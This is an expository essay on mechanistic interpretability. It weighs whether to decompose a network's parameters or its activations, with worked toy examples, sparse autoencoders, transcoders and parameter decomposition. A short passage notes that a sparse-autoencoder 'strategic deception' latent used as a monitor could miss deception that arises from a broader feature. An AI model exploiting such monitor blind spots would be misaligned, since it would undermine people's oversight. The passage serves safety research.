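# Parameters or activations: where to look for a neural network's mechanisms

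## Weights, activations and the parts of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the inside of a trained neural network to try to work out what algorithm it has learned. Chris Olah, who coined the name, compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program (Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a note of June 2022). Reverse engineers usually begin by taking the thing apart, but it is not obvious what to take apart in a neural network. The network has parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the network transforms any input. It also has activations, which are the numbers it computes internally for a particular input. Researchers disagree about which of these to divide into parts, and the disagreement is easier to follow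 on a network small enough to compute by hand.

### A forward pass with two neurons

An example network has two inputs, two neurons and one output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, here the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first neuron has the weights 1 and −1 and the second has the weights 2 and 1, so the weight matrix W has the rows (1, −1) and (2, 1). The output is twice the first neuron's activation plus the second's. Running the network from input to output is called a forward pass. Two examples follow.

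| Input | Weighted sums | Activations after the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 7) | (2, 7) | 11 |
| (1, 2) | (−1, 4) | (0, 4) | 4 |

The activations differ from one row to the next, while W and the two output weights stay the same. How much a given weight matters, however, depends on the input. On the input (1, 2), the first neuron's activation is zero, so setting both of its incoming weights to zero would leave the output at 4. The same edit on the input (3, 1) would reduce the output from 11 to 7.

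A language model does the same thing on a larger scale. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, whose several "heads" move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately and contains the neurons. Even the small research model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has 67 million parameters in four layers, with six heads and 3,072 neurons per layer.

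### Why layers, heads and neurons make poor parts

Engineers divide a network into layers, heads and neurons, but the learned algorithm doesn't necessarily follow these divisions. A whole layer is too coarse a unit, since thousands of neurons inside it may be doing unrelated things. Attention heads are finer, but a single computation can run across several of them. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose work comes largely from the interpretability company Goodfire, report this for the model above, based on their own decomposition method.

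Neurons look more promising, and some respond to one recognisable thing, but many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Its activity alone isn't enough to determine which kind of input it is responding to.

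The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, causing some interference between them. (A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents or responds to, though there is no agreed exact definition.) In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training a tiny network to compress a list of five numbers, one per feature, into two dimensions and then rebuild the list. The network compresses the list with h = Wx and rebuilds it with x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

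Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. In a regular pentagon, two neighbouring directions of length one have an inner product of about 0.31, so one active feature also produces a weak signal for its two neighbours. A slightly negative offset pushes these signals below zero, and the ReLU then sets them to zero. This works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far the result carries over from toy networks to real ones.

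Superposition probably doesn't fully explain why some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features, either. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on two features, even though there can be no superposition with only one neuron. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and still found polysemantic neurons.

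### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions and not single neurons, one can try to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder does this for the activations at one place in the network. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers,

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc),

and each entry of that list is a latent. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as

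x̂ = b_dec + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second drives most latents to zero on any given input, with λ setting how hard it pushes. Bricken and colleagues fitted such dictionaries to 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with anything from 512 to 131,072 latents. The network itself stays frozen throughout, and the training makes no use of what a direction does further downstream. Bricken and colleagues kept those downstream effects back as a check on the latents they had found.

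An autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, so anyone who splices an autoencoder into a working network has to deal with the error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes the error on the original input and adds it back as a constant, so that the spliced network gives the same output as before. This is sensible, but any explanation in terms of latents then leaves out whatever the error vector contributes to the behaviour.

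A transcoder has the same build and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its loss is ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus the same kind of sparsity penalty. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted it for tracing connections. Put an autoencoder before an MLP and another one after it, and the influence of an early latent on a later one runs through all the neurons in between, each with its own nonlinearity, so one has to work it out afresh for every input. Between two transcoder latents in different layers, the direct influence at a given token is a simple product:

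(activation of the earlier latent) × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder direction).

The first factor depends on the input, but the second is fixed once the transcoders are trained, so researchers can study it without running any text through the model. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder direction by the model's token embeddings. The highest-scoring tokens included surname fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent evidently responds to Polish and similar surnames.

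*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer version of the transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and is trained jointly with the transcoders at other layers to predict contributions to the outputs of all downstream MLPs.

These activation-based methods all look for features first and then circuits. A circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour, so it is hard to map the connections before finding the parts. Bricken and colleagues call the decomposition a foothold for starting on the circuits. But the dictionary depends on choices such as its size, since a larger one tends to split a latent into several finer ones (feature splitting).

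### Ablation, and a second look at neurons

To find out whether a part matters, researchers ablate it, which means they remove it or scale it down and see whether the output changes. Different kinds of ablation can give different results. In the two-neuron network, the intact output on the input (3, 1) is 11. Zero ablation, which sets the first neuron to zero, changes the output to 7. Mean ablation, which replaces the neuron's value with its average over the two inputs, which is 1, changes the output to 9. Researchers can also ablate a part partially by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1.

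Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used mean ablation to ask whether neurons deserve their bad name. Their test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance whether the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked units by their estimated effect on that preference, kept the top of the list as the circuit and mean-ablated the rest. If m is the size of the preference, then

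faithfulness = (m of the circuit alone − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated).

A perfect circuit scores 1 when everything outside it is ablated. In the reverse test, which ablates the circuit and keeps everything else, a perfect circuit scores 0 because nothing outside it can perform the task. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, and neuron circuits were about as small as those built from the latents of sparse autoencoders. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, where the last weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits in those coordinates were roughly a hundred times larger. A better method for estimating which neurons matter closed the rest of the gap.

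Grammatical agreement in templated sentences is a narrow test, but a different kind of comparison supports the same conclusion. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found many latents whose encoder and decoder directions both nearly coincide with those of a single neuron. In late layers, such latents account for roughly half of all latent activity, and often more. They are also the latents that reappear when one retrains the transcoder from a different random start. A neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder latent's, but its weaker ones still mix several topics. Neurons also do badly on narrow features. For a sample of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder latent had its strongest activation on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching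 neuron almost never did. So neurons are better parts than most of the field had assumed, at least late in the network and when strongly active, but they are still not a complete set of parts.

### Rank-one pieces of a weight matrix

Ablation works on weights as well as on activations. Zeroing the first neuron's incoming weights, as in the example above, removes one piece of W and leaves the rest. That piece is a rank-one matrix, meaning it has the form uvᵀ. It takes the inner product of the input with the direction v ("reads" v) and adds that multiple of the direction u to the result ("writes" u). The problem is that any weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways.

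The obvious way to split W is neuron by neuron. One piece reads (1, −1) and writes to the first neuron, and the other reads (2, 1) and writes to the second. But W is also the sum of a piece that reads (1, 1), the total of the two inputs, and writes (0, 1.5), and a piece that reads (1, −1), their difference, and writes (1, 0.5). On the input (3, 1) the total is 4 and the difference is 2, so the pieces contribute (0, 6) and (2, 1), which add up to (2, 7) as before. The difference piece writes to both neurons, so it doesn't belong to either one. On an input like (2, 2) the difference is zero, so deleting this piece doesn't change the output.

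Both splits sum to W exactly, so choosing between them requires another criterion. Parameter decomposition, the approach of Bushnaq and colleagues, looks for a split in which only a few pieces are needed on any one input. It can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition.

### What "mechanism" means

In causal modelling, "mechanism" has a fairly settled meaning, which is a function that maps causes to effects. In the two-neuron network, "subtract the second input from the first, and return zero if the result is negative" is a mechanism, and the activations 2 and 0 are its effects on the two inputs. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces this meaning into interpretability research and notes that researchers also use "mechanistic" far more loosely, for any study of a network's internals or for the output of a particular community.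 Even the strict meaning doesn't settle how large a mechanism is, since the whole network is also a function from causes to effects.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide a neural network's parameters or its activations into parts. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* argues that we should split the parameters into components according to their causal role in the computation. Olah argues that we must first break the activations into independently understandable pieces, because a parameter has meaning only through the activations it connects.

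## Why activations may show a computation's results and not the computation

The case for parameters begins with an argument against starting from activations. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticises methods that take one layer's activations in isolation and split them into features. It claims that these methods will probably find features of the activations rather than the features of the model that researchers want. The post uses four thought experiments to argue this, and readers raised several good objections in the comments.

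Features of the activations are, roughly, whatever parts give the shortest description, in bits, of the activations at a layer. Features of the model are, roughly, the ones that give the simplest graph of the network, where each node is a feature and each arrow shows that one feature helps to compute another. A simple graph has few arrows and separate clusters for separate jobs. A researcher could find features of the activations from a large set of activation vectors alone, but features of the model depend on what later layers do with those vectors.

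The argument then runs as follows.

1. Activations are functions of the inputs, and real inputs are full of statistical structure that comes from the world. A finite network can't use all of it, so some unused structure remains in the activations.
2. Some of the structure of the network's computation doesn't appear in any single layer's activations, because it lies in how later layers use them.
3. A method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation picks the parts that best fit the statistics of those activations.
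4. Such a method therefore fits used and unused structure alike, and it has no information for telling them apart.
5. So the features it finds are features of the activations, and they need not be features of the model.

Each of these steps could plausibly happen, but it is not yet known how large the mismatch is in practice.

### Structure in the data that the network doesn't use

Suppose a network computes a function of two numbers, x and y. Every input in the dataset happens to lie on a complicated curve, but the network doesn't use this relationship between x and y. Its activations will still trace out the curve, perhaps in a distorted form, and a sparse autoencoder will learn latents that represent it. If the data lay on a different curve, the autoencoder would learn different latents, even if the network's weights were the same.

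*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives a more realistic version. A language model trains on a large corpus without Wikipedia, and researchers then fit an autoencoder to its activations on text that includes Wikipedia. The autoencoder will probably find a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, though nothing in the model's training would have led it to dedicate a direction to that syntax. The post's second example shows why this could matter. An autoencoder fitted to a model that plays strategy games finds a latent for "strategic deception", but the model actually uses a broader feature for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in those games merely cluster together. A monitor built on the deception latent would miss deception that looks different but comes from the same broader feature.

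Networks with random weights have learned nothing, so they can show how much structure comes from the data. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another language model wrote a description of each latent and then used the description to judge which tokens the latent responds to. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test wasn't trivially easy.

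However, latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens than those in random models, which mostly responded to one or a few. Interpretability scores also distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small. So autoencoders do detect something learned in training, but a high interpretability score isn't enough to show that they have.

### Intervening on a feature

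One commenter proposed testing whether the model uses a feature by changing the feature during a forward pass and checking whether the output changes as expected. This is already common practice, and it rules out some features that have no causal role. One of the commenter's caveats was that a feature the network never learned may still feed into features it did learn, so changing it can affect the output.

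The direction that best detects a feature may not be the right direction for changing it. Suppose later layers read feature A as the first coordinate of an activation vector and feature B as the sum of the first two. The detector for A is (1, 0), but adding (1, 0) to the activations also raises B. To change A alone, one has to add a multiple of (1, −1).

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a more troubling problem with patching, which replaces part of the activations on one input with the corresponding part from another input. Patching a direction can change the output in the expected way by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. This can happen in a network with just three neurons. The first and third neurons copy the input, the second is always zero, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it normally depends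 only on the third. The input 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1), and the input 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If we run the network on 1 but set the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) to its value on 5, the activations become (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the network's normal output for the input 5. Neither of the direction's two neurons contributes to the output in normal operation, yet patching makes the direction appear to carry the input to the output.

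Makelov and colleagues also show that patching can succeed on a task where researchers had already located the true feature by analyzing the circuit manually. This is somewhat reassuring, but researchers usually look for features because they don't yet know the circuit.

Interventions may also fail to distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with either the encoder or the decoder directions fixed at random values, or with the decoder directions kept within 37 degrees of a random start. On a benchmark of targeted edits to a model's behaviour, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72. Decoder directions that could turn by up to 37 degrees could still learn something, but even so, a successful edit is weak evidence that a latent matches one of the model's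 own features.

A different reply is to train the dictionary on the network's output from the start, as *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes.

The method in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, runs the rest of the network, and penalises any difference between the new output probabilities and the original ones. Using a latent to represent structure that never affects the output therefore doesn't reduce the training loss. A stricter variant also penalises reconstruction errors at every later layer.

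This looks like a good answer to the problem of unused structure, and the post lists the method among the promising ones. But its authors replied that the method supports their argument, because if researchers need information about the network's later computations to find its features, the activations of one layer are not enough.

### A dictionary that differs from the network's own

In the second thought experiment, the network does use the structure in its activations, which lie on a one-dimensional curve in a ten-dimensional space. An autoencoder covers the curve with 500 latents, each for a short segment. The network uses 100 directions, which are coarser along most of the curve but much finer along a few stretches that matter for later layers. Both dictionaries are sparse and describe the curve well, but the activations alone don't show which stretches matter.

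Autoencoders seem prone to splitting curves into pieces. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) fits autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents to points on a circle and finds that extra latents slightly reduce the loss by dividing the circle into smaller arcs.

A paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, examines a more complicated case, in which a real language model detects that a line of text is about to reach its maximum width. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve, and discrete features tile this curve, giving approximate local coordinates. To compare the count with the line width, attention heads rotate one curve until it lines up with another at a particular offset. The features describe the position on the curve accurately enough, but using them to describe the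 comparison would require listing which features on one curve match which features on the other, even though the comparison is a single rotation.

If autoencoders were finding the network's own dictionary, repeated runs should find the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The runs shared just 30% of their features. Some of this instability may come from too little training, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the overlap between runs keeps improving substantially with more data. Paulo and Belrose also found that an older type of autoencoder was more stable.

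Even if every run learned the same features, those features could be wrong, so it helps to test autoencoders on data whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues made synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features but missed most of the rare ones.

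One commenter thought this second problem was less serious than the post suggests, because the autoencoder has found the right material and only breaks it down differently from the network, and it can be useful to study a computation at several levels of detail. The authors replied that the same argument would also defend raw neurons, even though the purpose of a decomposition is to find the right breakdown. Neurons describe the activations with no reconstruction error, and every feature that is a direction in activation space is a combination of neurons, so they too are the right material broken down differently.

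The commenter granted this but said that neurons lack a dictionary's main attraction, which is that people can read it. Knowing which human concepts a model represents would be a great achievement, even without knowing exactly how the model divides them up. I think the main difference between the two sides is that the authors want to find the parts of the computation, while the commenter would settle for a good translation into human concepts.

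However, the results on random baselines are also evidence against the translation, because readable latents can appear even where there is little or nothing learned to translate.

### Red squares

In the third thought experiment, a layer represents four kinds of object: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately, so the model's features are red, blue, square and circle. An autoencoder with four latents could learn these features or one latent for each kind of object.

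Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty. Suppose "red" and "square" are directions of length one at right angles, and a red square is their sum, which has length √2. With separate latents for colour and shape, both are active at strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ. With a single latent for red squares, that latent is active at strength √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. The compound latent has the lower penalty for any positive λ, so adjusting λ doesn't favour the separate latents.

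Autoencoders aren't always biased toward compounds. If an input contained three active features from one group and three from another, describing it by pairs would take nine active latents, while separate features would take only six. The authors use this kind of example to show that the statistics of the data determine which dictionary is sparser, while the later layers determine which one the network uses. The network may therefore use the less sparse dictionary, whether that is the one with compounds or the one with separate features.

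A commenter replied that the choice makes no difference to predictions. If a later unit responds to red, the red-square and red-circle latents will have the same effect on it, and together they cover every red object. A researcher who traces both connections will reach the same conclusion as one who traces a single connection from "red". This is correct for the four kinds of object in the data, but not for a red triangle. A network with a separate feature for red could respond sensibly to a red triangle, but the dictionary of compounds has no latent for it.

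*Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* accepts that compounds will probably generalise differently from the network, but defends them as case analysis. Software testers often divide inputs into classes that a program should treat alike, then test each class. Likewise, if a network's internals behave similarly for all red squares and differently for blue circles, researchers can check four cases instead of every possible image. This helps them check behaviour on familiar inputs but helps less with unfamiliar ones, where a safety researcher may most want to know what the network will do.

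### By-products of approximating a function

The fourth problem arises because networks often need several neurons to compute one quantity. The post uses ten neurons to approximate x², but three are enough to show the idea. If the activations are ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and the output weights are 1, 2 and 2, then the output equals x² at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and is linear between those points.

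At x = 3 the activations are (3, 2, 1). The output depends only on their component along (1, 2, 2), so adding (2, −1, 0) changes the activations to (5, 1, 1) but leaves the output at 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. The activations still vary along (2, −1, 0) as x changes. This variation is only a by-product of computing x², but an autoencoder has to reconstruct it along with the variation that affects the output.

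The important direction here is easy to spot from the output weights, but it is much harder to find in a layer that computes many functions at once. The post describes a hypothetical layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with each function spread over ten neurons, so that every neuron takes part in about twenty functions. Each function may have only one direction that later layers use, along with others that are by-products. Latents for the by-products would be active on roughly the right inputs and might look interpretable, but their interactions with the next layer would seem very complicated.

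A commenter answered that such latents would at least be active when the network needs x², and that researchers could find x² itself further downstream, for example with a transcoder. The authors thought that ordinary transcoders could probably do this, but with difficulty, because they would have to combine many latents to form x². The commenter also tentatively doubted that by-products overwhelm real autoencoders. Neither side had measured how common by-products are.

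### Which methods the argument covers

The argument applies to methods that explain one layer's activations in isolation, such as sparse autoencoders trained only on reconstruction, principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation), and the inspection of individual neurons. It doesn't apply in the same way to methods that use some information about the computation. These include transcoders, autoencoders trained on the network's output, and methods that combine activations with gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations.

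A method that draws on some information about the computation may still miss the mechanism. One commenter imagined inputs that lie on a curve in a plane, and a layer that rotates the plane. The layer's whole mechanism is one rotation, applied to every point. A transcoder for this layer would still divide the curve into segments and use a separate latent to map each segment to its rotated counterpart. The authors agreed that standard transcoders have this problem, and doubted that any published method, in its basic form, handles all of their examples.

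Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated a similar failure in an experiment. He used a layer that computes the absolute value of each input as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on varied data recovered these pieces almost exactly. He then made about 5% of the training inputs identical, with the value 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a new latent that is active on this one point p and writes the whole answer at once:

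p · ReLU(λ p·x − b).

One active latent is sparser than three, so the penalty favors this shortcut even though the layer doesn't treat p specially. The latent and the layer respond differently to small changes in the input. With λ = 1 and b = 2, raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 makes this latent write 1.1 in all three positions, while the real layer changes only the first.

Olah proposes penalising differences between the Jacobian of the layer and that of the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes with each input. In his example, the penalty removed the false latent but left some others slightly distorted. He presents the result as preliminary, and expects a perfect match to be undesirable in networks with superposition. The penalty also uses information about the weights, because the Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum of products of the input and output weights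 of its active neurons.

Olah and Apollo Research draw different conclusions about ordinary autoencoders. Olah argues that an autoencoder only describes what the activations contain, so badly chosen features may make the computation hard to follow but won't mislead anyone. He considers transcoders riskier because they offer a substitute for the computation itself. Apollo Research regards transcoders as a step in the right direction for the same reason, that they model more of the computation. Olah's argument holds as long as researchers treat latents purely as a description. But someone who uses a latent as a monitor, as in the strategic deception example, could be misled if they assume it will keep tracking the same thing on new inputs.

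The authors conceded that their argument isn't conclusive, and pointed out that they wrote only "may be doomed" in the title. Their examples are hypothetical, and nobody has an independent list of a large language model's features to compare a dictionary with. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* adds that there may be no unique algorithm for such a list to describe, and that the only features its author would definitively call true computational primitives come from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

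Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that researchers must decompose parameters. Apollo Research suggests three ways of adding the missing information: guessing the structure of the computation in advance, using activations or gradients from several layers, and using the weights. Weights are harder to work with because there are many more of them, but they contain the network's entire functional structure. To prefer weights to the other two options, one must also claim that mechanisms are vectors of parameters.

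## What it means for a mechanism to be a part of the weights

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) start from how a network acquires its mechanisms. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes all the weights together in many small steps. The full list of weights is a vector in parameter space, which has one dimension for each weight. Since training puts the mechanisms into this vector, Braun and colleagues find it natural to look for individual mechanisms among vectors in that space.

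The two-neuron network from the beginning has six weights, four in the matrix W and two for the output, which form the parameter vector (1, −1, 2, 1, 2, 1). One way to divide this vector is into (1, −1, 0, 0, 2, 0), which holds the first neuron's weights, and (0, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1), which holds the second neuron's. Each is a full set of weights that could be run as a network. On the input (3, 1), these two networks output 4 and 7, and the original network outputs 11.

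Consider a thought experiment about the knowledge that the sky is blue. Suppose a language model stores this fact once, using neurons scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues, who give this example, contend that a single vector in parameter space still implements the fact. The example makes their claim definite enough to test. Changing the weights along this vector should change the output when the model uses the fact, and removing the vector from the weights should leave the output unchanged when the model is doing something unrelated.

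They also list four things that a space of mechanisms has to allow for. A mechanism does part of what the network does, so the space should run from the whole network down to nothing. Parameter space has both ends, because the full parameter vector does everything the network does and the zero vector does nothing. They suggest that a vector lies between these if it is shorter than the full vector and points at least partly the same way. The space should also allow for mechanisms that spread across neurons, attention heads or layers, and a parameter vector can have entries in all of these. The last two requirements are superposition, in which a network computes more functions than it has neurons, and mechanisms that act on several dimensions at once, as a rotation does.

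Parameter space meets all four requirements, but this shows only that it can contain the mechanisms, whatever they turn out to be. It doesn't show that each mechanism is a single vector or help anyone choose among the countless sets of vectors that sum to the network's parameters.

### The conditions on a decomposition

Most of the content of the thesis is therefore in the conditions that a decomposition has to meet. Let θ be the network's parameter vector and f(x; θ) its output on the input x. A decomposition consists of components θ₁ to θ_C, together with a causal importance g_c(x) for each component on each input, which is a number from 0 to 1. The components have to add up to the original:

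θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C = θ.

This is parameter faithfulness. It is stricter than asking for the same behaviour, because networks with different weights can behave identically.

The next condition concerns ablation. Multiply each component by a mask

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c,

where r_c can be any number from 0 to 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A component with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full, and one with an importance of 0.3 can have any strength from 0.3 upwards. The decomposition is mechanistically faithful if

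f(x; m₁θ₁ + m₂θ₂ + … + m_Cθ_C) ≈ f(x; θ) for every choice of r₁ to r_C.

In words, one can ablate the unnecessary components in any combination, fully or partly, and the output hardly changes.

Giving every component an importance of 1 would satisfy this trivially, so a penalty on importance favours decompositions that need few components on any one input. Each component should also be simple, which prevents the whole network from counting as a single component.

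The two-neuron network shows two ways in which a component can be unnecessary. The piece of W that responds to the difference between the inputs contributes nothing on an input like (2, 2), where the difference is zero. The first neuron's piece contributes a weighted sum of −1 on the input (1, 2), but the ReLU turns this into zero. At half strength the piece would contribute −0.5, which the ReLU would also turn into zero. A piece's causal importance therefore depends both on whether it responds to the input and on what the rest of the network does with its contribution.

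### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

A simpler test, which would remove all the unnecessary components together and check the output once, isn't enough because components can cancel, as Bushnaq and colleagues explain. Suppose that on some input, component A raises the output by 3 and component B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so the simpler test would allow both to count as unnecessary. But removing either one alone changes the output by 3, so the stricter condition counts both as important on this input. This seems right, since both affect the output.

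Cancellation also makes it possible to invent components that have nothing to do with the network. Suppose a network has a single weight of 3, so it computes 3x. Someone trains one "expert" network for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, and each ends up with a weight of 3. They then add a remainder of −3, which makes the decomposition parameter-faithful, since 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. Only one expert is necessary on any input, and removing the other expert and the remainder together leaves the output unchanged.

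This decomposition wrongly describes the network as having separate machinery for positive and negative numbers. Testing other combinations exposes the mistake, since on a positive input, leaving the negative expert on as well gives 6x, and leaving the remainder on instead gives 0. One can build a misleading decomposition like this for a network of any size, because the remainder can always be defined as the original weights minus the experts.

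Bushnaq and colleagues take this to its extreme with a lookup table. For every input x in the training data, they invent a component θ_x that produces the right output on x, with an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. A remainder with an importance of 0 on every input makes up the difference. This decomposition reproduces the output perfectly on the training data, but it will fail on new inputs. One can construct it without looking inside the network, and it contains no information about how the network computes its output.

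The stricter condition also lets us combine explanations. Suppose one set of components explains the network's output on a sentence about grammar and another explains its output on a line of code. If unnecessary components never interfere, a network with both sets switched on will give approximately the right output on both inputs. We could then add inputs until the explanation covers the whole network. In the single-weight example, this fails at the first step, because combining the explanations for a positive and a negative input gives 6x.

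### From gradients to an adversary

Checking every combination is impossible in all but very small networks, so methods have to approximate the condition. They have done this in three ways, each stricter than the one before.

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues used gradient attributions, which estimate how much each component matters on a given input from how the output responds to very small changes in the weights. They kept the highest-scoring components, removed the rest, and trained the kept ones to reproduce the original output. This was in effect the weak test, because it removed all the low-scoring components at once.

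Gradients can also be misleading about larger changes. Suppose a neuron receives +1 from one component and −2 from another. The sum is −1, so the ReLU returns zero. A tiny change to either component has no effect, so both get an attribution of zero. But removing the second component would leave a sum of +1 and turn the neuron on. Braun and colleagues acknowledged that gradient attributions are approximate and can become unreliable. Their method also needed a good guess at how many components to keep, and each component used as much memory as the entire network.

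*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced the replacement. The method divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory, and later groups them into components that can span several matrices. A small neural network for each subcomponent learns to predict its causal importance. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, then penalises any resulting change in the output. If a subcomponent's predicted importance is too low, this random ablation will eventually damage the output, and training will raise the prediction.

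Both methods did well on the toy model of superposition that represents five features as the corners of a pentagon. The obvious candidates for its mechanisms are five rank-one matrices, one for each feature. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, cannot find them because it gives at most two pieces for a matrix of rank two. The January method found all five directions almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), but its components were about 11% too short. The June method got the directions right to three decimal places and the lengths to within 1%.

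Random ablations measure how a decomposition does on average, but the condition covers every combination, including rare, damaging ones. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary, a second optimiser that adjusts the strengths of the unnecessary subcomponents to damage the output as much as possible. The decomposition is trained to withstand this damage. They kept the random ablations, partly so that the method wouldn't focus on the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones.

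Predicting causal importance also now takes a much larger model. A single transformer reads the activations from all the network's layers and predicts the importance of every subcomponent at every position in the text. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, around eight times as many as the language model it helps to decompose. The method describes the network in terms of its weights, but it needs a large model that reads activations to work out which weights matter on a given input.

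### A small language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the 2026 method to a small language model of 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, six in each layer, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, the method used 9,972, counting those with an average causal importance above one in a million. At a typical position in the text, about 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero, which is 2.1% of those in use. That is an average of between eight and nine per matrix, while each matrix can have a rank of up to 768.

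The method's developers made all of these measurements, including those that follow. The original model has a loss of 2.71, where lower is better. With every subcomponent switched on, the loss is 2.72, slightly higher because the subcomponents don't quite add up to the original weights and this measurement leaves out the small remainder. With random ablations, the loss is 2.84. Keeping only the subcomponents whose importance is above zero gives 2.94. That increase is substantial, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The roughly 205 subcomponents therefore account for much of what the model does, but miss a good deal of what it learned later.

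Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily improve the figure of 2.94 by training for it directly. They chose not to because it measures what happens when all the unnecessary subcomponents are removed at once, and a decomposition such as the lookup table can do well on that without capturing the network's mechanisms.

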